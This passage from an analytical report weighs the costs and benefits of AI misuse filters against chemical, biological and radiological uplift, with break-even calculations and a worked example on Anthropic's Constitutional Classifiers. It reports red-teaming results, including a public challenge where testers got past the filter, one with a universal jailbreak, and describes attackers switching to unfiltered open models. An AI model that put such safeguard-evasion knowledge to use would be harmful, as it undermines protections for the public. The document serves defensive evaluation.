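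Neither figure measures the uplift for an attack. Answering questions is an early and relatively easy part of an attack, and a person who triples their score on a virology test may still be unable to keep cells alive. The laboratory trial comes closer to measuring the uplift used in the formula, but its estimate is less precise and the models it tested are just as old.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer, Amazon-led trial of a model that had not yet been released. In the trial, 527 non-experts wrote plans for mock chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used the model from the start, some used it to revise a plan they had already written, and some had only the internet. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group each came from. Gupta and colleagues counted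 the uplift as material if a score rose by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this test.

The chemical results show why a harmful response is a poor measure of harm. Experts judged the model's instruction to be expert-level in 69% of the model-assisted plans, yet these plans did not meet the test for material uplift over the internet. A red-teaming exercise that counted expert-level answers would have made the model look very dangerous. However, the test is strict, so the model may still have provided some uplift, and nobody carried out the plans.

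Amazon then trained the model against the radiological weakness and updated its content filter. When retested, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Measuring uplift before and after a mitigation is much closer to what a developer needs than measuring attack success. But a pass does not determine the share s, because a mitigation would pass whether it lowered the gain from 11% of the scale to 9% or removed it completely.

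### From laboratory skill to an attack

If an attack has several necessary steps that succeed or fail independently, making one step five times as likely to succeed makes the whole attack five times as likely to succeed. Forecasters expect a much smaller effect on risk. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 experts and skilled forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and it rose to 0.7% when they were told to imagine a repeat of the Active Site trial in which 25% of people with models succeeded and 5% of people without them did.

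A fivefold uplift in the laboratory therefore only slightly more than doubled the forecast risk, probably in part because the forecast includes accidental releases, which help for novice attackers would not affect. The break-even formula uses the absolute increase, which is 0.4 percentage points. If these forecasters are right, a perfect filter on every model would have a break-even cost ratio of about 0.004 a year in that scenario, and one developer's filter would have a lower ratio.

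Such forecasts deserve some caution. The same people had expected 27% of participants with models to complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did, and the virologists' forecasts were the least accurate. In an earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models reached certain capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. According to METR, a model was already beating 94% of individual virologists on such questions in early 2025, but in the laboratory trial that followed, models helped less than most forecasters had expected.

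Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, builds the chain explicitly from historical cases, expert judgement and comparisons with similar events. In this model, AI enables another 10 in every 100 science graduates to make a dangerous pathogen and also helps them plan the attack. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. This increase of 0.85 percentage points is about twice the increase in the forecasters' scenario. The two estimates are fairly close for numbers of this kind, but both depend heavily on opinion.

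### The share of the uplift a filter removes

A filter that cuts the attack success rate by 30% could remove almost none of the uplift or almost all of it, depending on how many answers a person needs and how many tries they get at each. In the running example, the rate falls from 10% to 7%. If attempts are independent, somebody who can try 50 times to get one answer has a 97.3% chance of getting it, down from 99.5%. But for somebody who needs answers to 20 different questions and has one try at each, the chance of getting all of them falls by a factor of more than 1,000.

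*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum, Kirk and colleagues, deals with this by measuring time. The developer pays testers to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests and records how long they take. If the safeguards would have led to a ban, the developer adds the time needed to recover from it. This gives an estimate of E(r), the total time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests.

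Their uplift model combines this with two other estimates. A *time-cost curve*, p(t), gives the chance that a novice succeeds after spending time t on an attempt. A *willingness-to-pay* distribution, f(t), describes how long people are prepared to spend before giving up. With a attempts a year and a harm cost of H per success, the annual expected harm is

a × H × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral averages the chance of success over people with different amounts of patience. The developer calculates it with no assistant, with an unprotected assistant and with a protected one, changing only the time-cost curve. To get the curve for the protected assistant, it shifts the unprotected curve to the right. If a novice makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them, and the chance of success at the later date is the one the novice would otherwise have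 had at the earlier date. (The published formula for the risk with no assistant contains the unprotected assistant's curve, but the definitions call for the curve with no assistant.)

A simplified, invented case shows how this gives s. Suppose a plan has no chance of success until the person has put in a certain number of days, and a fixed chance after that. Without an assistant it takes 100 days. With an unprotected one it takes 200 requests at five a day, or 40 days, and the filter adds 30. If patience follows an exponential distribution, these shares of people last long enough:

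| | Days needed | Average patience 30 days | Average patience 200 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 100 | 3.6% | 61% |
| Assistant without filter | 40 | 26.4% | 82% |
| Assistant with filter | 70 | 9.7% | 70% |

The filter cancels half of the 60 days that the assistant saves. It removes (26.4 − 9.7)/(26.4 − 3.6), or 73%, of the uplift among the less patient people, but only about 54% among the more patient. A developer therefore needs to know how long would-be attackers persist as well as how the filter performs, and evidence about persistence is very scarce.

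Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and say that some of its assumptions are false but that a developer can make them all conservative. One assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed, but more people might try if they had a helpful assistant. The model covers only novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt, and it fits poorly where a few requests can cause serious harm.

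Conservative assumptions suit a safety case, which has to show that the remaining risk is below a limit, but they can mislead a developer deciding whether a filter is worth its cost. Overestimating the number of attempts makes the filter look more valuable, and underestimating the time it adds for attackers makes it look less valuable, though both are conservative in a safety case. Calculating the break-even ratio requires the average of the plausible values for each input.

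The share s can also fall suddenly after release if somebody finds a way past the safeguards and passes it on. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the safeguards failed completely, and the risk took about three months to cross the developer's limit because attempts take a long time. A developer that watches for such failures and fixes them within a month would keep most of the filter's benefit in that scenario.

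### Attackers who switch to another model

A person blocked by one model can use another. Some capable models are open, so anyone can download them and run them without the developer's filter. Zhang and colleagues raise the same concern about refusals, which are easy to recognise and may send a determined user elsewhere. They suggest that misleading answers might deter attackers better, but a filter that mistakenly gave legitimate researchers false answers would do much more harm than one that refused them.

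In the time-based example, suppose an open model would let the person succeed in 60 days. With the filter on, the protected assistant takes 70 days, so switching to the open model is faster. Among people with an average patience of 30 days, the share who last long enough is then 13.5% instead of 9.7%. The filter still provides about three quarters of its original benefit, but strengthening it would add nothing, because nobody has to spend more than 60 days. If a better open model cuts the time to 45 days, only about a quarter of the benefit is left, and at 40 days there is none.

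This calculation assumes that everybody knows about the open model and switches at once. In practice, some people will give up after a refusal, or lose weeks working out how to run a model themselves. The filter's benefit will therefore decline more gradually than in the example. Even so, a developer should estimate how long its model will stay ahead of the open ones, and count the benefit only for that period. Spreading a large one-off cost over five years would be a mistake if open models are likely to catch up within one.

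Attackers can also switch between commercial models. If two companies offer equally capable models and neither has a filter, adding a filter to only one of them prevents very little of the uplift, while adding filters to both could prevent most of it. Each company could correctly calculate that its own filter isn't worth the cost, even when filtering both models clearly is. A regulator deciding whether to require filters on all commercial models should therefore compare the requirement's total benefit with its total cost. The trial by Zhang and colleagues measured the uplift from several companies' models together, so no single developer can claim that its filter would remove all of that uplift.

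### Carrying the uncertainty through the chain

Multiplying uncertain numbers makes the result more uncertain than any of them. If each of four independent factors could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of about 9. If each could be wrong by a factor of 10, the product could be wrong by a factor of 100. (These are 95% ranges for quantities whose logarithms follow normal distributions.)

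The earlier example had five attempts a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. If the 95% range is a factor of 3 either way for the number of attempts and a factor of 10 either way for the chance of success, the expected number of successes without the model would range from about 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 16 a year. With the uplift ratio of 1.42 from the Active Site trial and an average s of 0.5, the central estimates give 0.00105 events averted a year. But the break-even ratio depends on the mean, which is higher, at about 0.0024, because the high values raise the average more than the low values reduce it. About a quarter of that mean comes from the worst 2.5% of cases for attempts and baseline chance. There is also a 14.5% probability that the model provides no uplift, in which case the filter prevents nothing.

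More red-teaming would do little to narrow this range, since it only provides evidence about s. A developer that wants a better estimate would have to learn more about how many people make serious attempts and how often they would succeed anyway.

The calculation also assumes that the factors are independent, although a better model could raise several of them at once. If AI increases the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success by 20% each, the expected harm is multiplied by 1.2⁴, which slightly more than doubles it. Researchers often represent such connections with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows run from each uncertain quantity to the ones it influences. Each quantity has a probability distribution that depends on the quantities pointing to it. Changing one quantity, such as a model's score on a hacking test, then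 changes the probabilities of all those it influences, directly or indirectly.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built networks of this kind for nine types of cyberattack, using those four factors. For one type, nine security experts estimated how each factor would change as AI systems solved harder tasks on two benchmarks. They gave a range for each estimate, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. The researchers fitted distributions to the answers, repeatedly drew random values from them and combined the results. In seven of the nine networks, the AI systems of the time increased the expected harm, and AI that could reliably do every task in the benchmarks increased it much further.

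For the other types of attack, language models provided the estimates in place of human experts. In the case where Murray and colleagues could compare them, the language models predicted a lower total risk than the humans did, and with less uncertainty. The count of seven out of nine therefore depends a good deal on the language models' estimates, though one human expert checked these for implausible values.

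The human experts disagreed most about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, and less about probabilities. This is a problem for a rule based on averages, because one high estimate can dominate the result. Suppose eight experts think a filter would prevent 0.001 attacks a year and a ninth thinks it would prevent 0.1. The average is 0.012, twelve times the estimate given by eight of the nine. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. A developer can still repeat the break-even calculation with each expert's estimates separately. If the filter is worth its cost on all nine sets of estimates, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If only one expert's estimates justify the filter, the developer knows whose reasoning to examine.

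A network that includes the damage per attack also gives expected loss directly. To value a filter, the developer would run the network with and without the filter's effect and compare the difference in expected loss with C. Multiplying that difference by H would count the damage twice.

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose that companies and governments use Bayesian networks to set limits on acceptable risk. Their main example is phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to steal passwords or money. They find that many existing limits rely only on what a model can do in tests and have little connection to evidence about actual harm. A network lets a developer revise its estimates as new evidence arrives. For phishing, this could include thousands of real incidents a year, enough to expose a badly wrong estimate fairly quickly.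 But for an engineered epidemic, a developer might wait decades without learning whether the true annual risk was 0.1% or 1%.

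## Stating the costs when the harm is hard to price

Few developers could defend a single figure for what a poisoning or an epidemic would cost. Without one, they can still calculate the *break-even harm cost*, the lowest cost of the harm at which the mitigation pays for itself. Rearranging the cost-ratio rule shows that this equals C/Δ.

In a hypothetical case, people make 200 serious attempts a year to get a model's help with an attack. A filter lowers the fraction of attempts that succeed by 0.03, and each success has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to the harmful event. The filter then averts 200 × 0.03 × 0.001 = 0.006 events a year. If it costs 10 million dollars a year, the break-even harm cost is 10 million divided by 0.006, or about 1.7 billion dollars per event.

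The developer can now compare this figure with the range of costs it considers plausible:

- If the event would cost between 5 and 50 billion dollars, the whole range is above break-even. The filter is worth adopting, and a better estimate of the harm wouldn't change that.
- If the event would cost between 50 and 500 million dollars, the whole range is below break-even, and the developer should skip the filter.
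- If the event would cost between 500 million and 20 billion dollars, the range lies on both sides, and the decision depends on how likely the higher values are.

When the range of harm estimates includes the break-even figure, the developer should compare that figure with the average harm, not the most likely one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the event would cost 500 million dollars and a 20% chance that it would cost 20 billion. The average is 4.4 billion, so the filter is worth adopting even though the event would probably cost less than the break-even figure of 1.7 billion. A developer that can't agree on such probabilities could look for a cheaper filter. At 3 million dollars a year, the break-even harm cost falls to 500 million, the bottom of the range, so the filter would at least break even whichever estimate is right.

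The break-even figure is only as good as the estimate of events averted. The weakest number here is the 1 in 1,000, and the result changes in proportion to it:

| Chance that a successful attempt leads to the event | Events averted per year | Break-even harm cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.06 | 170 million dollars |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.006 | 1.7 billion dollars |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0006 | 17 billion dollars |

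C and H must also cover the same unit and period. A developer that divided the yearly cost of 10 million dollars by the reduction per attempt, 0.03, would get a break-even harm cost of 333 million dollars, a fifth of the correct figure. If the 10 million were a one-off cost for a filter that lasted three years, the developer would have to count the events averted over all three years, and the correct figure would fall to about 560 million dollars.

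### Break-even analysis in government

Circular A-4, the US government's guidance to federal agencies on analysing the costs and benefits of proposed regulations, covers this method. When benefits that an agency can't quantify are likely to be important, the Circular recommends a "threshold" or "break-even" analysis to find how small those benefits could be before the rule stopped being worth its cost. The 2003 version is now in force again because the White House's Office of Management and Budget rescinded its November 2023 revision in early 2025 (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). The economist Cordes (2026) still supports an update, with some reservations, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*.

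If the harm includes deaths, agencies convert them into money using the *value of a statistical life*, which is the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their risk of dying, not the price at which anyone would agree to die. If 100,000 people would each pay 100 dollars to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, together they would pay 10 million dollars to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is 10 million dollars. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports that US agencies use figures of about that size or higher.

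At 10 million dollars per death, the filter's break-even harm cost of 1.7 billion dollars equals about 167 deaths. If the event would also do 700 million dollars of other damage, just under 100 deaths would be enough to break even. Most people would find it easier to judge whether an attack could kill 100 people than whether it would cost 1.7 billion dollars.

### What is it worth to reduce AI risk?

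Jones, an economist at Stanford, applies the value of a statistical life to the risk that AI causes human extinction. Removing a 1% risk of death would be worth 100,000 dollars to each person, more than annual US GDP per person, about 85,000 dollars. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

How much to spend also depends on how far spending lowers the risk. Jones gives a rough formula:

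s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of GDP to spend, δ is the risk, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of a person's remaining life in years of average consumption. If a life is worth $10 million and average consumption is $56,000 a year, v is about 180. With η at 0.01 and δ at 1%, the right-hand side is 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

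The full model gives much higher figures. Its baseline is a 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. With these inputs, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, even if it gives no weight to future generations. In 10 million simulations with varied inputs, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly those where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

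A direct break-even calculation doesn't support the baseline figure, at least in the March 2025 version of the paper. The recommended spending would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about 33,000 dollars per person at 10 million dollars a life. But that spending is 15.8% of GDP, or about 13,400 dollars per person per year and 134,000 dollars over the decade. The programme would break even only if a life were worth about 40 million dollars. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units, because the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but treats spending as a share of a ten-year period.

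Even a smaller programme, spending 1% of GDP a year, would not break even under the baseline assumptions. It would cost about 8,500 dollars per person over the decade and prevent about 3,300 dollars' worth of expected deaths. It would break even if the risk of extinction were about 2.5% instead of 1%. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median answer was higher than that, at 5% or 10% depending on the question. His argument therefore still works for people who accept the survey's estimates, but not for those who think the risk is about 1% and that spending is no more effective than the model assumes.

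Shulman and Thornley apply the same idea when the risk is unknown instead of the harm cost. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, they say that their risk estimates needn't be accurate, because it is often enough that the risk exceeds some low value. Starting mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, they calculate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster in the next decade, which is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. The estimate is largely a matter of judgement and assumes that the risk is the same in every decade of the century. But some of the measures they discuss, such as better protective equipment and safer laboratories, would cost far less than 1% of GDP and could therefore pay for themselves at a much lower risk.

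Brian Jackson and David Frelinger of RAND have looked at less extreme disasters. RAND describes their 2025 report as considering what must be true for the benefits of preventing and preparing for AI incidents to justify the cost. They used cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters as analogies and arrived at plausible scenarios costing from millions of dollars to billions or more, according to *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026). The filter's break-even point falls within that range, so a developer would have to decide which scenarios its filter could prevent.

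A RAND analysis from March 2026 applies break-even analysis to a major national investment in research on trustworthy AI. According to a summary on the discussion site Society Speaks, it considers a range of assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. Suppose such a programme cost 10 billion dollars and was meant to prevent a disaster that would cost 1 trillion dollars. To break even, it would have to lower the disaster's probability by 1 percentage point. For a 10-trillion-dollar disaster, 0.1 percentage points would be enough. It is hard to know whether research would achieve either reduction, because nobody can measure its effect on 1,000 attack prompts before paying for it.

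### Prices from invented disasters

Insurers already estimate the cost of attacks that have never happened. *Dark Speculation* proposes doing the same for AI. It quotes a scenario that the US government's terrorism insurance programme sent to insurers in 2024, in which a car bomb scatters radioactive caesium in central Atlanta. The scenario specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. Carpenter (2026) argues in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the government should run this exercise for the most severe AI risks.

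*Dark Speculation* proposes that one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group of underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. Keeping the groups apart should make it harder for the writers of a frightening scenario to decide how much weight it gets. The detail also matters, because a scenario that depends on many unlikely steps may look less probable once they are all written down.

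This could help a developer whose range of harm costs includes the break-even point. The underwriters would only have to say whether the average cost was likely to be above $1.7 billion, which is easier than giving an exact figure. But insured losses are only part of H. An insurer's estimate for the Atlanta bomb would omit most of the harm to people without insurance, so a developer would have to add it. Scenarios also can't include disasters nobody has imagined, so a total based on scenarios will probably be too low.

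### Costs that fall on other people

Much of the harm from a misused model falls on people who have no connection with its developer. Suppose the event in the filter example would cost society 5 billion dollars, of which the developer would bear 500 million through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. The filter averts 0.006 events a year, so it saves society 30 million dollars a year on average and the developer 3 million. If the filter costs 10 million a year, it is worth adopting for society but not for a developer that considers only its own money. Because the developer bears a tenth of the harm, the event would have to cost society about 17 billion dollars for the filter to save the developer as much as it costs.

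The developer may not bear all of the mitigation cost either. Suppose 4 million of the 10 million dollars is the value that legitimate users lose when the filter refuses their requests, and the developer loses only 1 million of that in revenue. Its private cost is 7 million dollars, and it breaks even on the filter if the event would cost society about 12 billion. For some harms, this could lead a developer to filter too much. A rude reply that becomes a news story may do more damage to the company than to anyone else, while the users whose harmless requests are refused bear most of the cost of preventing it.

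For catastrophic harms, though, the developer will usually do too little. Even a company that is legally liable for the whole loss can't pay more than it owns. Shulman and Thornley add that competing companies may cut corners, and that the company most likely to release a dangerous model is the one that most underestimates the danger. Jones thinks that AI companies' actions have huge effects on others and that the outcome without government intervention is almost certainly inefficient. He raises the possibility of taxing the chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research.

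Jackson is more hopeful about companies' own incentives. If damaging AI incidents become common, a company that manages them well could keep more of the technology's benefits and so overtake a rival that developed or adopted it sooner. This seems plausible for a faulty agent that deletes a customer's database, since the customer will notice and may leave. It is much less convincing for an epidemic, because most of the victims are not customers and may never learn which model the attacker used.

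A regulator should use society's costs on both sides of the comparison. A developer should report both calculations, because the difference between them shows how large a fine, subsidy or legal requirement would have to be to change its decision. In the original example, where the developer bears the filter's whole cost, the developer would need to expect a loss of at least 1.7 billion dollars from the event, rather than 500 million, for the filter to be worth adopting.

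### Filters that miss the most dangerous attackers

The calculations so far multiply an average reduction by an average harm, which is correct only if the two are uncorrelated. A misuse filter may well stop careless amateurs but miss skilled attackers, who are the most likely to do serious damage.

Suppose 90% of attackers are ordinary and 10% are capable. A successful attack by an ordinary attacker does 1 unit of harm, and the filter lowers the probability of success by 0.5. A successful attack by a capable attacker does 100 units, and the filter has no effect.

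| | Share of attackers | Harm if successful | Reduction | Harm averted per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Capable | 0.1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 10.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Multiplying the average harm by the average reduction gives 10.9 × 0.45 ≈ 4.9 units. The harm actually averted is 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.45 units per attacker, so the shortcut overstates the filter's value about elevenfold. In general, the average harm averted is

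mean of Δ × mean of H + covariance of Δ and H

The covariance is negative when the reduction tends to be smaller where the harm is greater. Here it is about −4.5, which cancels most of the apparent benefit.

The shortcut can also understate the benefit. If the filter had no effect on ordinary attackers but lowered the capable attackers' probability of success by 0.5, the shortcut would give 10.9 × 0.05 ≈ 0.5 units, while the true figure would be 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5. A developer could wrongly reject a specialised filter for dangerous biology because it barely changed the overall attack success rate.

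To avoid both errors, the developer should calculate the harm averted separately for each kind of attacker and then add the results. The test must therefore include capable attackers, who are expensive to hire. But lowering their probability of success by only 0.05 would avert 0.1 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.5 units of harm, slightly more than the filter's whole benefit against ordinary attackers. A developer with a limited testing budget would therefore learn more from testing whether the reduction for capable attackers is 0 or 0.05 than from measuring the 0.5 reduction for ordinary attackers more precisely.

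### Harms with no finite average

Some kinds of harm vary so widely that rare, enormous events dominate the average. Suppose every event costs at least 100 million dollars, and the probability that it costs more than h is

Pr(H > h) = √(100 million / h)

Half of these events would cost less than 400 million dollars, and about three quarters would cost less than the filter's break-even figure of 1.7 billion. But a tenth would cost more than 10 billion, and a hundredth more than 1 trillion. Events a hundred times as costly are only ten times less likely, so larger events add more and more to the average cost, which is infinite.

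The cost-ratio rule fails when the expected loss is infinite. The loss is infinite with or without the filter, so comparing the two totals doesn't show whether the filter is worth adopting. The expected harm averted is also infinite, so using that instead would justify any price for even the smallest reduction in risk.

Real losses must have some limit, but the choice of limit determines the result. In the following table, any loss above the limit counts as equal to the limit.

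| Largest possible loss | Average loss per event | Most the filter is worth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion dollars | 1.9 billion dollars | 11 million dollars |
| 1 trillion dollars | about 20 billion dollars | about 120 million dollars |
| 100 trillion dollars | about 200 billion dollars | 1.2 billion dollars |

Past incidents can't show which row is right if no event close to the limit has happened. Simulation doesn't help either, because without a limit the simulated average tends to keep rising as the developer adds draws.

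Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) makes the best-known argument about such harms, often called the dismal theorem. It assumes that scientists have too little data to rule out extreme warming, so the probability falls only slowly as the warming gets worse. It also assumes that people suffer more from each further loss as they get poorer, without any limit as their consumption approaches zero. Together, these assumptions make the expected loss of welfare infinite, even though people can lose only a finite amount of money, which implies that society should be willing to give up almost everything to remove the risk. Weitzman didn't recommend this, but concluded that the analysis needs a limit on the loss, that economists have little basis for choosing one, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can mislead if it ignores the extremes.

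William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only in the special case where the probability of worse outcomes falls slowly enough and the loss of welfare grows without limit. The second condition would also imply that people would pay almost anything to avoid a minuscule risk of extinction from an asteroid, and they plainly don't. Robert Pindyck showed in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that limiting how much a further loss can hurt makes the answer finite. Depending on the rest of the distribution, society might then even pay more to avoid a risk with very improbable extremes than one with more probable extremes.

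These replies are persuasive against the infinite result, but Weitzman's practical problem remains, because the finite answer still depends heavily on a limit that nobody can measure. The same problem arises when people decide how much future generations count. Shulman and Thornley object to basing government policy on the view that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed, since this could require extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. They think governments should count the interests of people alive now, and pay for further protection of the distant future to the extent that citizens want it.

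For many decisions, the developer doesn't need to settle the limit. In the example, the filter is worth its 10 million dollars a year with any limit above about 8 billion. Choosing a limit of 1 trillion instead of 10 billion would matter only for a more expensive filter, such as one costing 50 million. H is also the same for all mitigations against the same catastrophe, so the developer can rank them by how much each dollar lowers the probability. The developer would then know which mitigation to buy first, but not when to stop.

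## Worked decision: a misuse filter

Anthropic has published enough about its Constitutional Classifiers to work through most of the decision with real numbers. The 2025 filter stops most attacks but uses a lot of compute, while its 2026 successor uses far less. A developer with an unfiltered model could adopt either filter or neither.

### What the tests measured

The main test in *Constitutional Classifiers* used automatically generated attack prompts aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. It included 5,681 prompts of kinds the filter had not been trained on. Attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the filter and, according to Anthropic's announcement, 4.4% with it. The announcement mentions 10,000 prompts, so 5,681 is the more cautious number to use.

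Those percentages correspond to about 4,886 successes without the filter and 250 with it. With uniform priors, the posteriors are Beta(4887, 796) and Beta(251, 5432). The mean reduction is 81.6 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from about 80.5 to 82.6. The probability of a reduction of at least 50 points is effectively 1.

The attempts are not independent, since there are about 568 for each question. If outcomes within a question have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is about 58, and the 5,681 attempts carry as much information as 98 independent ones. The interval then widens to roughly 74 to 90 points. Even with a correlation of 0.5, equivalent to only 20 independent attempts, the probability of a 50-point reduction is about 0.99.

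The test also graded whole responses, whereas a real user sees the text as the model writes it. In a separate check of 10,000 attempts, the filter cut off 117 responses only after harmful text had appeared. Counting all of those as successful attempts would lower the reduction by about one percentage point.

The 82-point drop is weaker evidence about real attackers than it seems, because the researchers discarded prompts that failed even on a model with no safety training, which raised the unfiltered success rate. In the earlier figures for attacks written by human testers, the success rate fell from 14% to 0.5%, a drop of only 13.5 points. The relative reductions are almost the same, at 95% and 96%. But the 0.5% comes from a prototype that refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A developer has to take the attack success rate and the refusal rate from the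 same version, because Anthropic did not test a filter with both a 0.5% attack success rate and a 0.38% refusal rate.

Determined people can also keep trying, so a 95% fall in successful attempts doesn't mean that 95% of serious attackers fail. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a filtered model for a week, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight dangerous questions in the first five days. Four people then did, one of them with a *universal jailbreak*, a single technique that works on nearly every question in a field. However, the attackers had an automatic grader to tell them when they had succeeded, which a real poisoner would lack, and Anthropic left the filter unchanged all week.

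*Constitutional Classifiers* gives a simple model of how the filter affects a project with many steps. It assumes each step succeeds 95% of the time with full help from the AI and 50% of the time with partial help. Based on the best human tester, an attacker facing the filter gets full help on 60% of steps and partial help on the rest, so a step succeeds 77% of the time. The filter then cuts the chance of finishing a 50-step project by a factor of tens of thousands, but cuts the chance of finishing a five-step project by only about 65%. The true share of the uplift removed could be well below either figure, because the model doesn't account for retrying failed steps and the tester faced the prototype that refused 44% of traffic.

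### What the filter costs

The 2025 filter added 23.7% to the cost of inference, the computing needed to run a model for its users. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the successor's overhead at roughly 1% on traffic to Claude Opus 4, a large model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "in some models" the classifiers that block bioweapons material are "close to 5% of total inference costs". The two figures are compatible because the same filter accounts for a larger share of the total cost when the model it protects is cheaper to run.

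To turn these into dollars, suppose that each year a developer spends 1 billion dollars on inference and answers 10 billion requests. Suppose also that a wrongly refused request costs the user 1 dollar on average, in lost time or a worse answer. These three numbers are invented, but the refusal rates are Anthropic's. The calculation treats every added refusal as a mistake.

| | 2025 filter | 2026 successor |
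|---|---|---|
| Added computing | 23.7%, or 237 million dollars | about 1%, or 10 million dollars |
| Added refusals | 0.38%, or 38 million dollars | 0.05%, or 5 million dollars |
| Mitigation cost (C) per year | 275 million dollars | 15 million dollars |

The 0.38% figure is uncertain. It comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic notes that the increase was not statistically significant. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the successor, reports only 0.073% for its own version of the older design. Anthropic describes the successor's refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original, but the drop from 0.073% is about a third. The difference hardly matters for the 2025 filter, because nearly all of its cost is computing. Using 0.073% lowers the yearly cost from $275 million to $244 million.

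The table leaves out salaries. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before it launched one of its 2026 models. For a filter that costs 15 million dollars a year to run, the salaries of the people who build it could easily exceed the cost of computing.

### The break-even harm cost

The harmful event here is a chemical or biological attack that kills about 5,000 people. At 10 million dollars a death, H is 50 billion dollars. By the earlier formula, the expected number of attacks averted is a × p₀ × (U − 1) × s. The first four rows of the table list these four inputs, which are all assumptions. For simplicity, we assume both filters remove the same share.

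| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Chance of success without AI | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Uplift ratio (U) | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3 |
| Share of uplift removed (s) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Attacks averted per year | 0.000012 | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| Break-even harm cost, 2025 filter | 23 trillion dollars | 275 billion dollars | 8.6 billion dollars |
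| Break-even harm cost, successor | 1.25 trillion dollars | 15 billion dollars | 470 million dollars |

The middle uplift ratio is close to the estimate from the largest laboratory trial. The high ratio is the top of the range given by Amodei, who estimated that models in mid-2025 were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas.

In the middle case, a developer should reject the 2025 filter and adopt the successor. Both filters avert the same attacks, so the decision changes because the successor has a lower computing cost. To see what could reverse the decision again, we can change one input to the successor's calculation at a time and leave the others at their middle values.

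| Input changed | Break-even harm cost | Adopt at H = 50 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 attempts a year instead of 5 | 37.5 billion dollars | Yes |
| Filter removes 0.3 of the uplift instead of 0.5 | 25 billion dollars | Yes |
| Uplift ratio of 1.1 instead of 1.4 | 60 billion dollars | No |
| Chance without AI of 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 | 75 billion dollars | No |
| Classifiers take 5% of total inference cost instead of about 1% | 58 billion dollars | No |
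| A wrong refusal costs 20 dollars instead of 1 | 110 billion dollars | No |

This table omits the attack success rate because that rate is evidence only about s, and changing s alone doesn't change the answer. Buying another 50,000 attack prompts would therefore be a poor use of this developer's money. The developer would learn more by asking some chemists how much they lose when the filter refuses a request.

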